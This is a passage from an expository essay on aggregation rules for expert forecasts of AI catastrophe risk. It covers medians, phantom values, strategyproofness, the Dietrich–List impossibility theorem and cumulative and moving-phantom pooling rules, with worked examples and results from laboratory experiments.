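A forecaster's stake distorts the median only if it moves their report across the median, or if their belief was at the median to begin with. If E believes 30% and reports 90% to cause alarm, the median doesn't change, because E was already above it. It also doesn't change if an optimist who believes 1% reports zero. If the AI executives in Jacob Coxon's account softened their fears on a panel as he says they do in the press, a median would not correct for it.

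### Panels with an even number of members

The proof needs an odd number of reports. With an even number, the usual method of taking the midpoint of the two middle reports brings back some of the problems of the average. Suppose four forecasters report 1%, 3%, 6% and 7%, which gives a midpoint of 4.5%. If the forecaster at 6% reports 9% instead, the middle reports become 3% and 7%, and the group figure rises to 5%, which is closer to 6%. The forecaster at 3% can likewise pull the figure closer to 3% by reporting zero. Rollmann (2020), in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, compares this to manipulating an average, except that the limit is the next report in the ranking instead of the end of the scale.

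The gain is at most half the distance to the next report, so it is negligible on a large panel with closely spaced forecasts, and it is easy to remove anyway. Dietrich and List mention always taking the lower of the two middle reports, which is strategyproof but favors low figures, or picking one of the two at random. Another solution uses Moulin's formula, which has three phantom values when there are four forecasters. The organizer can set one at 0%, one at 100% and the third at a figure announced beforehand, such as last year's forecast. If that figure is 4%, the rule publishes 4%, and the forecaster at 6% can no longer raise it. If the figure lies outside the range between the two middle reports, the rule publishes the nearer of the two. A panel with an odd number of members can still produce an even number of forecasts, because some members may skip a question.

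### Is the median less accurate?

A median depends only on how many reports are on each side of it, so a crank gains no extra influence by reporting a more extreme number. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". But the median limits the influence of well-informed people in the same way. If E reports 30% after finding strong evidence that nobody else has seen, the median is the same as if E had reported 6%.

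On ordinary forecasting questions, this loss seems to matter less than the protection. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report on an AI forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared medians and means of human forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a test set covering politics, economics, technology and other topics. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

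| Forecasters | Average responses per question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) | 8 | 0.1110 | 0.1123 |
| General public | 49 | 0.1450 | 0.1586 |

The median beat the mean in both groups, by about 1% for the superforecasters and about 9% for the public. The larger gap would make sense if the public's forecasts contain more careless answers. When an event is very unlikely, someone who carelessly answers 50% raises the mean substantially but barely moves the median.

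The evidence is weaker for AI catastrophes. The respondents had no obvious stake in the answers, so the comparison shows how the rules handle honest mistakes, not strategic reporting. The Brier score also barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 5%, a forecast of 1% understates the risk fivefold but worsens the average score by only 0.0016, about the same as the gap between the scores of the superforecasters' median and mean.

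The essay *Metaculus and medians* criticizes Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, for reporting medians. Its example is the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, for which Metaculus had 817 predictions from 203 users of how many people would be infected that year. The headline "community prediction" was about 248,000, the median of the pooled distribution, which also gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections. By the essay's calculation, the mean was about 1.73 million, seven times the headline. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean about 2,316. Somebody deciding how much vaccine to buy needs to know about the bad outcomes, which the headline left out. A comment below the essay gives an AI example. If a community thinks there is a 40% chance that unaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills everybody and a 60% chance that it kills one person, the median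 number of deaths is one.

This complaint applies to questions about quantities, where one number has to stand for a whole distribution. For a yes/no question, the probability is all a planner needs to know about the event to calculate an expected value. The essay's other complaint does apply to yes/no questions. It quotes a friend of the author who objects that Metaculus users "can't size your bets", so someone who knows a subject well counts for no more than someone guessing. The author would like to hear from a user who is willing to go against everyone else, as long as that user stands to lose a lot by being wrong.

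The essay concedes that medians resist outliers. If one user in 25 gives a figure a hundred times higher than everyone else's, the mean comes out about five times too high. The discussion below the essay suggests publishing the mean next to the median so that readers can choose. On a panel with stakes, forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate again if newspapers reported the mean. Under a median alone, no forecaster had a reason to report a figure on the other side of the median from their target. Now some do, so the median of the reports may differ from the median of the targets. On the invented panel, if E reports 100%, D can bring the mean closer to 10% by reporting zero, which also lowers the median from 5% to 2%.

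The median, like the other three pools, can also lose information when forecasters have separate evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence for it, and that common ways of pooling opinions have the same defect. Suppose that all five members of a panel start from 1%, and that each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each now honestly puts the risk at 2.9%. The median, average, trimmed mean and logarithmic pool are all 2.9%, but somebody who had seen all five pieces of evidence would put the risk at 71%. If the forecasters' evidence is mostly the same, 2.9% is about right. Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether the evidence is separate or shared.

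### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested averages and medians on volunteers. The experimenter gives each person a target and pays them more the closer the group's result comes to it, so a vote that differs from the target is strategic. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had participants vote on how much of a public good to provide, with the mean of the votes deciding. They wanted to see how far people would misstate their assigned preferences, because theories disagreed. A 2005 version, *Mean voting rule and strategical behavior*, also compared the mean with the median. Later experimenters cite their results as evidence that people find the extreme vote when it is easy to work out.

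Louis and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Each member had a target and earned 100 points minus the distance between the target and the result. A third of the students played under the mean, a third under a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest votes, and a third under the median. The conditions were very favorable to manipulation, because students could see everyone's targets and had at least 20 seconds to watch the votes come in and change their own.

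The theory predicts that the more votes a rule drops, the closer the strategic result comes to the median target and the further it gets from the middle of the scale. On the invented panel the corresponding figures are 20%, 10% and 5%. The experiment bore this out:

| Rule | Average distance from the equilibrium | Average distance from the honest result | Average distance from the median target |
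|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.63 | 8.45 | 16.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.30 | 9.41 | 13.26 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale. A statistical fit of the group results put 77% of the weight on the equilibrium and 23% on honest voting. Trimming made people only slightly more honest. Under the median, people with the middle target voted almost exactly as theory predicts, and the group result was close to their target. The experimenters chose the sets of targets to bring out differences between the rules, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than random targets would give.

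Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, gave a harder task to 120 participants in Karlsruhe. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Some groups used the mean and others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three shares added up to 100. The scaling is necessary because medians taken separately on linked questions may not add up to the required total, but with it the median rule is not fully strategyproof. In two of the four sets of targets, one member of the group could have gained by misreporting, but none of the participants in that position found out how.

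Under the mean, 6% of votes were honest. In the rounds where people knew only their own target, 21% voted honestly the first time and 2% the fifth time, so they learned to exaggerate even without seeing what the others wanted. Under the median, 19% of votes were honest, three times as many but still a small minority, even though honesty was usually a best reply. Most of the dishonest votes were harmless. About 60% of all votes under the median were best replies to honest votes from the others, and many of these came from people who could not affect the result and seem to have known it. When participants could see one another's targets, 42% of those whose vote decided the outcome voted honestly, against 19% of the rest. Some people said in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others. Participants still earned more under the median, averaging 39.3 points per round compared with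 33.3 under the mean.

For a risk panel, this means the median can be sound even when most of the individual reports are not. If an organizer pools by the median and later reuses the individual answers, for example to compare company staff with academics or to plot the spread of opinion, those answers may not be honest.

People may report less strategically outside the laboratory. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students at the same university vote on how to divide real money between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden project, using the mean of the votes for some students and the median for others. They found much less strategic voting than in the laboratory studies. These students had no assigned target and no payment for getting close to one, so their position was closer to that of an expert filling in a confidential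 survey. But an expert with $44 million in company shares has far more at stake than the students did, and so more reason to work out which report would serve them best.

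## Why does no rule protect forecasts of several linked risks?

A median protects one published number. Organizers often want several, such as the risk from each possible cause of a catastrophe, and their medians can contradict one another. Suppose forecasters X, Y and Z split the risk of an AI catastrophe between misuse by people and loss of control over the AI. These are the only causes, and they cannot both happen.

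| | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Y | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Z | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% |

Each forecaster's estimates for the two causes add up to their estimate of the total risk, and the same is true of the averages. But the medians put the total risk at 10% and its only two causes at 1% each.

An organizer could try to fix this by scaling the medians to add up to 100%, as Puppe and Rollmann did in their budget experiment. The median for "no catastrophe" is 90%, so the medians of the three outcomes add up to 92%. Dividing each by 0.92 gives 1.1% for each cause and a total risk of 2.2%. But X can exploit the scaling by reporting 9% for loss of control as well as for misuse. The medians then become 1%, 9% and 90%, which need no scaling, and the total risk rises to the 10% that X believes.

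### The impossibility theorem

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that every repair of this kind has some such weakness. In their model, each forecaster gives a probability to every event in a set that also contains the events one can build from them with "not", "and" and "or". The pooling rule has to accept any coherent forecasts, meaning forecasts whose probabilities fit together, and publish a coherent group forecast. If the set contains more than one yes/no question, no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

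- Non-manipulability: no forecaster can ever move the group figure for any event towards their own probability for it by misreporting.
- Consensus preservation: if all the forecasters report the same probabilities for everything, the rule publishes those probabilities.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one forecaster whose report the rule always publishes.

The example panel has three yes/no questions (misuse, loss of control, either), so the theorem applies to it. A rule can meet any two of the conditions. A dictatorial rule is non-manipulable and preserves consensus. A rule that publishes the same forecast whatever the panel reports is neither manipulable nor dictatorial. Averaging the forecasts preserves consensus and has no dictator.

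### Why the conditions conflict

The proof first shows that under a non-manipulable rule, the group figure for an event can depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. Suppose someone reports 9% for misuse, and the group figure for misuse is 4% if they report 1% for loss of control but 6% if they report 5% for loss of control. Then a person who believes 9% and 1% can pull the misuse figure towards their own 9% by claiming 5% for loss of control. If the group figures were reversed, a person who believes 9% and 5% could do the same by claiming 1%. Similar arguments cover group figures at or above 9%. If several forecasters change their answers to other questions, the argument applies to each person's change in turn.

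The logarithmic pool fails for linked risks. Baccelli and Stewart (2020) point out in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that, unlike the average, it does not treat events separately. On the example panel, it puts the total risk at 4.3%. If X swaps the figures for the two causes, reporting 1% for misuse and 9% for loss of control, the pooled total rises to 5.4%, although X's own total is still 10%.

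Under a non-manipulable rule, the group figure stays the same when a forecaster changes their report to match it, which is the test used in the discussion of averages.

Now let $\mathbf{a}$ be the list of the panel's reports on misuse and $\mathbf{b}$ the list of its reports on loss of control. Because the rule pools each question separately, the group figures are $f(\mathbf{a})$ for misuse, $g(\mathbf{b})$ for loss of control and $h(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})$ for the total. They have to add up:

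$$h(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}) = f(\mathbf{a}) + g(\mathbf{b})$$

Consensus preservation implies that if everyone reports zero for an event, the group figure is zero. Setting $\mathbf{b}$ to zero therefore gives $h = f$, and setting $\mathbf{a}$ to zero gives $h = g$. All three functions are the same, and

$$f(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}) = f(\mathbf{a}) + f(\mathbf{b})$$

The median breaks this equation, since it gives 10% on the left and 1% + 1% on the right. The only functions that satisfy it and always lie between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, $f(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w_i a_i$, with no negative weights. Consensus preservation makes the weights add up to 1, so the rule must be a weighted average. (Aczél and Wagner proved the general version of this step in 1980, and McConway did so in 1981.)

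But a weighted average fails the matching test, as the plain average did on the panel of five. A forecaster with weight $w$ who moves to the group figure shifts that figure by $w$ times the distance they moved. The shift is always zero only if $w$ is 0 or 1, because a forecaster with weight 1 already agrees with the group figure. Since the weights sum to 1, one forecaster must have all the weight, which makes the rule dictatorial.

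Averaging probabilities avoids a related problem that arises with yes/no verdicts. Suppose one expert accepts two claims, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects the statement that both are true. If we write the verdicts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, the averages are two thirds for each claim and one third for both being true, which is coherent. Judging each claim separately while preserving consensus leads to dictatorship with verdicts but to averaging with probabilities. Probabilities don't avoid the manipulation problem, though Dietrich and List remark that one might have expected them to.

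### Opportunities and incentives

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the classic result on strategic voting from the 1970s, shows that with more than two candidates, practically every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misstating their ranking. The theorem can be applied to forecasts by treating each possible group forecast as a candidate, but it allows people to rank the candidates in any order. Someone who believes 5% might prefer a published figure of 90% to one of 6%. If forecasters had preferences like that, even the median on a single question would be manipulable. Moulin's theorem avoids this problem by assuming single-peaked preferences, which rule out such rankings.

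Dietrich and List ask only whether a forecaster could move a pooled figure towards their own, without considering whether the forecaster would want to. The proof also works if the forecaster's own figure is a target instead of a belief, provided that the target is coherent.

However, an opportunity to manipulate the forecast is not always an incentive to do so. When X exploited the scaled medians, the total rose to 10%, but the figure for loss of control rose from 1.1% to 9%, further from the 1% X believes. Whether X is better off depends on which figures X cares about. A shareholder may care only about the headline total, and a campaigner for controls on misuse only about the misuse figure, so for them the opportunity is an incentive. Somebody who wants the whole forecast to be right may be no better off. The definition also counts a lie as a manipulation if it overshoots, such as one that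 moves the group figure from 4% to 90% when the forecaster believes 5%.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi argue in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* that nobody can predict actual manipulation without specifying the decision at stake and people's preferences over its outcomes. They cite a 1991 theorem by Zhou, which shows that if people may have any convex preferences, a strategyproof rule can produce only results that lie along a single line. Convex preferences are roughly those where people like a compromise between two results at least as much as the worse of the two. A line can cover every probability for one yes/no question, but not every forecast of three outcomes. They leave open whether a good strategyproof rule exists in their own model, where only beliefs differ.

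Dietrich and List add that forecasters can manipulate the result only if they know roughly what the others will report, can work out a useful lie, and are willing to tell it. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, nobody worked out such a lie under the scaled medians.

### Quantities other than probabilities

Dietrich and List (2026) extend the result to linked quantities of any kind. In their example, a panel forecasts a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP. The median forecasts of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median forecast of GDP is €2,900 billion. The average forecasts are also inconsistent.

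Forecasts of AI risk often have this form, because panels ask how likely some development is and then what will follow if it happens. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050 at 90%, 30% and 50%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 10%, 40% and 4%. Their overall risks are 9%, 12% and 2%. The median answers to the two questions are 50% and 10%, which imply a risk of 5%, but the median overall risk is 9%. The average answers imply a risk of 10.2%, but the average overall risk is 7.7%. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence has the same structure, because its dates are conditional on the event.

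The 2026 theorem drops the earlier theorem's consensus preservation condition and requires that the rule treat forecasters alike, which is stronger than having no dictator. It also requires neutrality between two camps. If the panel splits into two groups, each unanimous, and the rule publishes the first group's forecast, it must publish the first group's new forecast when the two groups swap forecasts. No non-manipulable rule that accepts all consistent forecasts and always publishes a consistent result meets these conditions.

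The theorem applies only if at least three quantities can conflict even though every smaller subset of them is consistent. The chances of an event by 2040, by 2050 and by 2060 can't conflict in this way, because the only constraint is that the chance can't fall as the date gets later. Taking the median forecast for each date never breaks that constraint, so forecasts of dates can avoid the theorem in a way that forecasts of causes can't.

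### Pools that update on shared evidence

Ordinary averaging is open to manipulation, and it also handles evidence badly. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* distinguishes six kinds of evidence, according to who learns it and whether it concerns an event that the panel forecasts. Ordinary averaging fails to update properly on any of them, and Dietrich's theorems lead to forms of geometric averaging. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) had already shown that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, meaning that pooling forecasts and updating on shared evidence gives the same result in either order.

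The logarithms that this pool averages have no upper or lower limit, so a forecaster who knows the other reports can always hit their target exactly. With three equally weighted forecasters, X should report probabilities in proportion to

$$\frac{(\text{X's target})^3}{(\text{Y's report}) \times (\text{Z's report})}$$

for each outcome. Honest reports pool to 2.1% for each cause. If X reports 89.8% for misuse, 0.014% for loss of control and 10.2% for no catastrophe, the pool publishes X's beliefs of 9%, 1% and 90%.

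*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* uses this kind of lie to prove that no externally Bayesian pool for three or more outcomes is strategyproof. The theorem assumes that the pool is continuous, treats forecasters equally, preserves consensus and does not ignore the reports, and that every outcome has positive probability. It measures distance using the logarithms of probability ratios.

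The theorem also needs Genest's regularity conditions, which its statement leaves out, because its proof relies on his result. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, describe all the pools that update in this way, and they too need extra conditions to single out the logarithmic pool.

Without such a condition the theorem is false, and a pool built from medians is a counterexample. The pool takes the median of the forecasters' ratios of misuse to loss of control, which is 1 on the example panel, and the median of their ratios of "no catastrophe" to the geometric mean of the two causes, which is 30. These two medians imply probabilities of 3.1% for each cause and 93.8% for no catastrophe. Shared evidence multiplies everybody's ratios by the same factors, so this pool updates correctly. It is also strategyproof under the theorem's measure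 of distance, because the logarithms of the two ratios form perpendicular axes and the pool takes a separate median on each.

This pool does not meet a condition stated explicitly in the same paper's main theorem, which is about trading formulas. The condition is that the published ratio between two outcomes must depend only on the forecasters' ratios between those two. So the logarithmic pool is certainly manipulable, but by this measure other pools that update on shared evidence need not be.

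Dietrich and List's theorem still applies to the pool of medians. If X copies Y's forecast, the total rises from 6.3% to 10%, which is what X believes, while the misuse figure falls from 3.1% to 1%.

This conflict does not arise for a single yes/no question. Shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the plain median updates correctly, and it is also strategyproof.

### What an organizer could give up

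An organizer could give up coherence and publish the separate medians, 1% for each of the two causes and 10% for the total. Each median is strategyproof on its own question, but people will use the figures together. A government that adds up the causes will plan for a 2% risk, while a newspaper that quotes the total will report 10% from the same panel.

A larger panel may not remove the contradiction. A thousand people split about equally among the beliefs of X, Y and Z would produce the same three medians. Dietrich and List prove in the 2026 paper that the contradiction becomes less likely as the panel grows if the forecasters judge independently and, for every quantity, each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating it and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. They call these assumptions very unrealistic.

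Giving up consensus preservation doesn't help. Without it, the additivity argument still shows that each group figure is a weighted sum of the reports plus a constant. Any forecaster who has influence but isn't a dictator can then move a figure in either direction. Apart from dictatorships, the only non-manipulable rules publish a forecast fixed before anyone reported. Dietrich and List's proof also holds if the rule has to respect a consensus only when everybody is certain about everything.

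Limiting the questions does help. An organizer who asks only for the total risk can publish the median of 10%, but learns nothing about its causes. Dietrich and List discuss a compromise in which the organizer takes medians on a few basic questions and calculates everything else from them. Nobody can manipulate the basic figures, but the choice of basic questions can change the result a great deal:

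| Basic questions | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, loss of control | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Misuse, either | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Loss of control, either | 9% | 1% | 10% |

An organizer with a stake could choose the row they liked best, and forecasters can still manipulate the calculated figures.

If the basic events can happen together, the organizer also needs a rule for combining their probabilities. The rule in the 2023 version treats the events as independent, so it can contradict a forecast that the whole panel shares. Suppose everyone puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 10%, the chance of an AI-assisted power grid collapse at 10%, and the chance of both at 8%, because the same security failure would allow either. The rule would publish a 1% chance of both.

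Medians also stay coherent if, for any two forecasters, one gives a figure at least as high as the other's for every risk. The same person is then in the middle on every question, so the medians are that person's forecast. X and Y don't fit this pattern, since each is more worried than the other about one of the causes. An organizer who relied on this pattern would have to reject any report that broke it, including honest ones.

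### Settling for an equilibrium

A strategyproof rule makes honesty a best choice for each forecaster, whatever the others do. An organizer could settle for a weaker requirement, which economists call Nash implementation. People may then report anything, but every equilibrium of the procedure must produce the figure that the rule would give for their true beliefs.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi show that a rule can be implemented in this way only if it satisfies "recursive invariance", meaning that the group figure does not change when each forecaster's belief moves any part of the way towards it. With three or more forecasters, this property is also sufficient if the rule satisfies "no veto power", meaning that when all the forecasters except perhaps one agree, the rule publishes what they agree on.

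The average fails recursive invariance, because it falls when X's misuse forecast moves towards it. The geometric median has both properties. It is the forecast with the smallest total distance to the forecasters' own, and is unique when their number is odd. On the example panel it equals the average, 3.7% for each cause, because the three forecasts are equally far apart. If X exaggerates directly away from the geometric median and reports 11%, 0% and 89%, the average for misuse rises to 4.3%, but the geometric median doesn't change.

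Collecting reports and publishing their geometric median isn't enough, because X could still shift the median by changing the direction of the exaggeration. In Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi's procedure, each forecaster submits a whole number and a list of what everyone on the panel believes. If all the lists match, the organizer applies the rule to them. If only one list differs, the organizer applies the rule to that list instead, but only if its author, judging by the beliefs the others attribute to them, would not prefer the result to the one from the matching lists. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by dissenting if the others describe their beliefs correctly, but may be able to get a result they prefer if the others don't. If the lists disagree in any other way, the organizer applies the rule to the list from the forecaster with the winning number.

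The procedure requires forecasters to know one another's beliefs and the organizer to know their shared tastes. The model does not cover a forecaster whose target comes from stock options rather than belief. The procedure would also be hard to run on a real panel, because with 339 experts, as in LEAP, each would have to describe the beliefs of 338 others.

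## Can forecasts of dates and of causes be pooled without rewarding misreports?

A panel that forecasts dates can take the median at each date separately and doesn't need the more elaborate geometric-median procedure. Each forecaster's probabilities for "by 2030", "by 2040" and "by 2060" cannot fall as the date gets later, so the medians cannot fall either. The medians for dates are therefore always consistent with one another, whereas medians for causes can conflict.

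### Honesty at every date

Laraki and Varloot call a pooling rule level-strategyproof if no forecaster can ever pull the pooled probability for any date towards their own by reporting a different curve. Let $P_i(a)$ be forecaster $i$'s probability that the event happens by date $a$, and let $F(a)$ be the pooled probability. If $F'(a)$ is the pooled probability after $i$ reports some other curve, then at every date

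$$|F(a) - P_i(a)| \le |F'(a) - P_i(a)|$$

As with the median, $P_i$ can be the curve that a forecaster would like to see published instead of the one they believe.

Because the inequality holds at each date, it also holds for any weighted sum over dates. A forecaster who cares only about 2030 and one who cares equally about every year until 2100 both do best by reporting their curves honestly, and the organizer needn't know which dates each cares about. Nobody needs to know in advance which date will matter, either. If a government later decides to act because the chance by 2035 has passed some threshold, no forecaster could have moved that figure closer to their own by misreporting.

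Laraki and Varloot prove that every such rule that treats forecasters alike takes the median, at each date, of the $n$ reports and $n+1$ phantom values. The phantom values cannot fall as the date gets later.

### The middlemost and proportional curves

Two of these rules stand out. The middlemost-cumulative takes the plain median at each date. The proportional-cumulative adds evenly spaced phantoms, which for three forecasters are 33% and 67%, the same at every date. Suppose U, V and W forecast when some level of AI will arrive:

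| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | Between 2030 and 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| V | 20% | 55% | 80% | 60% |
| W | 5% | 15% | 90% | 85% |
| Middlemost-cumulative | 20% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Proportional-cumulative | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Average | 22% | 40% | 77% | 55% |

For 2030, the proportional-cumulative takes the median of 5%, 20%, 33%, 40% and 67%. Its result of 33% is a phantom that nobody reported.

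Unlike the middlemost-cumulative, the proportional-cumulative spreads the forecast out. The difference is clearest when the forecasters' curves never cross, because the middlemost-cumulative then returns the middle forecaster's whole curve. With three such forecasters, the proportional-cumulative follows the one with the earliest dates for the first third of the probability, the middle one for the next third, and the one with the latest dates for the last third. Laraki and Varloot like this because each expert contributes the part of their forecast that differs most from the others'.

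The proportional-cumulative can leave odd gaps, though. If three forecasters report 40%, 20% and 5% by 2030, and 60%, 30% and 10% by 2040, it gives 33% for both dates. It therefore gives the 2030s no probability, even though all three gave that decade at least 5%. The middlemost-cumulative gives that decade 10%.

At early dates, where probabilities are low, both methods have the same weaknesses as on a single yes/no question. The middlemost-cumulative can ignore a large worried minority, and the proportional-cumulative gives a small one a lot of weight. At late dates, the proportional-cumulative favors the doubters instead. If a tenth of the panel gives 90% by 2100 and the rest give 99.9%, it publishes 90%, although the average is 98.9%. Its curve would therefore show more doubt at both ends than most of the panel feels.

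The choice between the rules comes down to three properties:

| Property | Middlemost | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty preservation: a period that everyone rules out gets zero | Yes | Yes |
| Plausibility preservation: a period that everyone considers possible gets more than zero | Yes | No |
| Proportionality: if each forecaster is certain of one date, the result is the average | No | Yes |

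Certainty preservation requires the phantoms to stay the same at every date, because a phantom that rose during the 2030s could give that decade some probability even if everyone ruled it out. Plausibility preservation requires them to keep rising unless they are at 0% or 100%. A rule that satisfies both must therefore have every phantom at 0% or 100%, which means it publishes the report at the same rank at every date, whether that is the highest, the lowest, or one in between. The middlemost-cumulative is the even-handed choice among these rules. With an even number of forecasters there are two middle curves, and the organizer has to pick one in advance. The proportional-cumulative is the only level-strategyproof rule that satisfies proportionality.

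No other rule avoids the trade-off. Suppose each forecaster is certain of a single date, and the organizer wants the pooled forecast to give each of those dates some probability, not necessarily equal. Laraki and Varloot prove that with three or more forecasters, no level-strategyproof rule can do this and preserve plausibility. If plausibility must hold for events made up of separate intervals, such as "in the 2030s or the 2050s", the only level-strategyproof rules that preserve it are dictatorial, at least when time is continuous and the rule respects unanimous forecasts.

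An organizer can still publish both curves. Honesty is a best choice under each rule at every date, so no forecaster has to trade off one curve against the other. By contrast, when a mean was published beside a median, some forecasters could gain on the mean by misreporting.

### "By 2040" but not "in the 2030s"

The protection against misreporting covers questions of the form "by date X" but not "between X and Y". U believes there is a 10% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2040, but the middlemost-cumulative gives 30%. If U reports 30%, 30% and 60% instead of 40%, 50% and 60%, the published curve becomes 20%, 30% and 80%, which puts exactly 10% on that decade. However, this also lowers the published figure for 2040 from 50%, which matches U's belief, to 30%. A forecaster who cares about the curve would not misreport in this way, but one whose grant application depends on the 2030s might.

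A cleverer rule would not help, because the chances of "by 2030" and "between 2030 and 2040" have to add up to the chance of "by 2040". Making the rule strategyproof for intervals as well as dates therefore brings back the additivity that led to dictatorship in the case of causes. An organizer who knows that readers will care about a particular decade can ask a single yes/no question about it and publish the median forecast, but that median may contradict the published curve.

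### Averaged curves and median years

If the organizers average the curves, U can get 40% for 2030 by reporting 95%. Since U's curve can't fall afterwards, U also has to report at least 95% for later dates, which raises the average for 2060 from 77% to at least 88%, further from U's 60%. That would deter a forecaster who cares about distant dates, but not one who only wants a headline about 2030.

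Another common practice is to ask each forecaster for the year by which they give the event a 50% chance, and to publish the median of those years. If we draw straight lines between the dates, U's median year is 2040, V's is about 2039 and W's is about 2049, so the published year is 2040. Both of Laraki and Varloot's rules also reach 50% in 2040. On a panel with an odd number of members, the middlemost curve reaches 50% as soon as most of the forecasters' median years have arrived. Evenly spaced phantoms don't change this, because half of them lie above 50% and half below. The averaged curve does not reach 50% until about 2045.

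Taking the median of forecasters' median years therefore gives those with single-peaked preferences over dates no reason to misreport, but it doesn't show the spread. To show the spread, a survey can ask for the years at several probabilities. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking medians of probabilities at fixed dates is equivalent to taking medians of dates at fixed probabilities. LEAP publishes median years for 25%, 50% and 75%, so its figures are close to three points on the median curve.

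The protection is weaker for LEAP's question, because readers have to multiply two medians to get an overall chance. Suppose a forecaster gives the event an 80% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2050, which makes 20% overall. If the panel's medians are 80% and 50%, readers will calculate 40%. When this forecaster's 80% is itself the median, lowering it might bring the median down to 70% and the calculated chance to 35%, closer to the forecaster's own 20%. Asking for the overall chance by each date, with the remainder meaning "later or never", would remove this opportunity to misreport.

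*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* also shows that the median curve is better calibrated than the average when experts are independent and well calibrated (meaning that things they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time). The median is also sharper (less spread out) if the experts' curves all have the same basic shape, because the average adds the experts' disagreement to their individual uncertainty. These results favor the median, but AI experts are hardly independent, since they read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks.

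### Causes and moving phantoms

The cumulative rules make sense only when outcomes have a natural order, and causes have none. In the earlier example, X gives 9% to misuse and 1% to loss of control, Y gives 1% and 9%, and Z gives 1% to each. If an organizer treated "misuse" and "misuse or loss of control" like "by 2030" and "by 2040", the middlemost-cumulative would give 1% for misuse and 9% for loss of control. Listing loss of control first would swap the two figures.

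Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) take a different approach in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, which studies how citizens might divide a city budget. They note that their results could also apply to probabilities, which must add up to a fixed total, as budget shares do. Their moving-phantom rules start with $n+1$ phantoms at zero for every category. The phantoms then rise in the same way for each category, and at every moment the rule takes the median of each category's reports and phantoms. The sum of these medians rises with the phantoms, and the rule stops when the sum reaches 100%.

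Freeman and colleagues prove that forecasters can't gain by misreporting, even though their reports affect where the phantoms stop. Suppose first that a forecaster misreports while the phantoms stay where an honest report would have left them. By the argument for the ordinary median, each category's figure either stays the same or moves away from the forecaster's target. If the figures move by 10 points in total, the sum of the medians is off by at most 10 points, and the phantoms have to move to correct it. That correction can bring the figures back towards the target by at most 10 points, so they end up no closer to it than under an honest report.

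Their preferred rule, called independent markets, keeps the phantoms evenly spaced between zero and a rising top value. On the panel of X, Y and Z, the phantoms stop at 0%, 27%, 55% and 82%. For misuse, the median of the phantoms and the reports of 1%, 1% and 9% is 9%. The median is also 9% for loss of control and 82% for no catastrophe, so the published total risk is 18%, though nobody on the panel puts it above 10%.

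Freeman and colleagues show that the same result would come from a game in which each person can put up to one credit on each category, and each category's share is proportional to the credits put on it. X, Y and Z all put the maximum on "no catastrophe". X also puts about a third of a credit on misuse, and Y puts about a third on loss of control. This is a sensible way to ensure that a minority's favorite project gets some money, but with rare risks it inflates the total probability of catastrophe.

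Freeman and colleagues point out that independent markets can produce a forecast outside the range of the reports, and that keeping one phantom at 100% and one at zero, except at the start and end of the process, prevents this. With that change, the rule gives X, Y and Z 5%, 5% and 90%. Another moving-phantom rule, which picks the forecast with the smallest total distance from the reports, gives the same result. On this panel many forecasts tie for the smallest distance, including Z's own forecast of 1%, 1% and 98%, and this second rule breaks ties in favor of the most even split, which here means the highest total risk.

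### Measuring distance in percentage points

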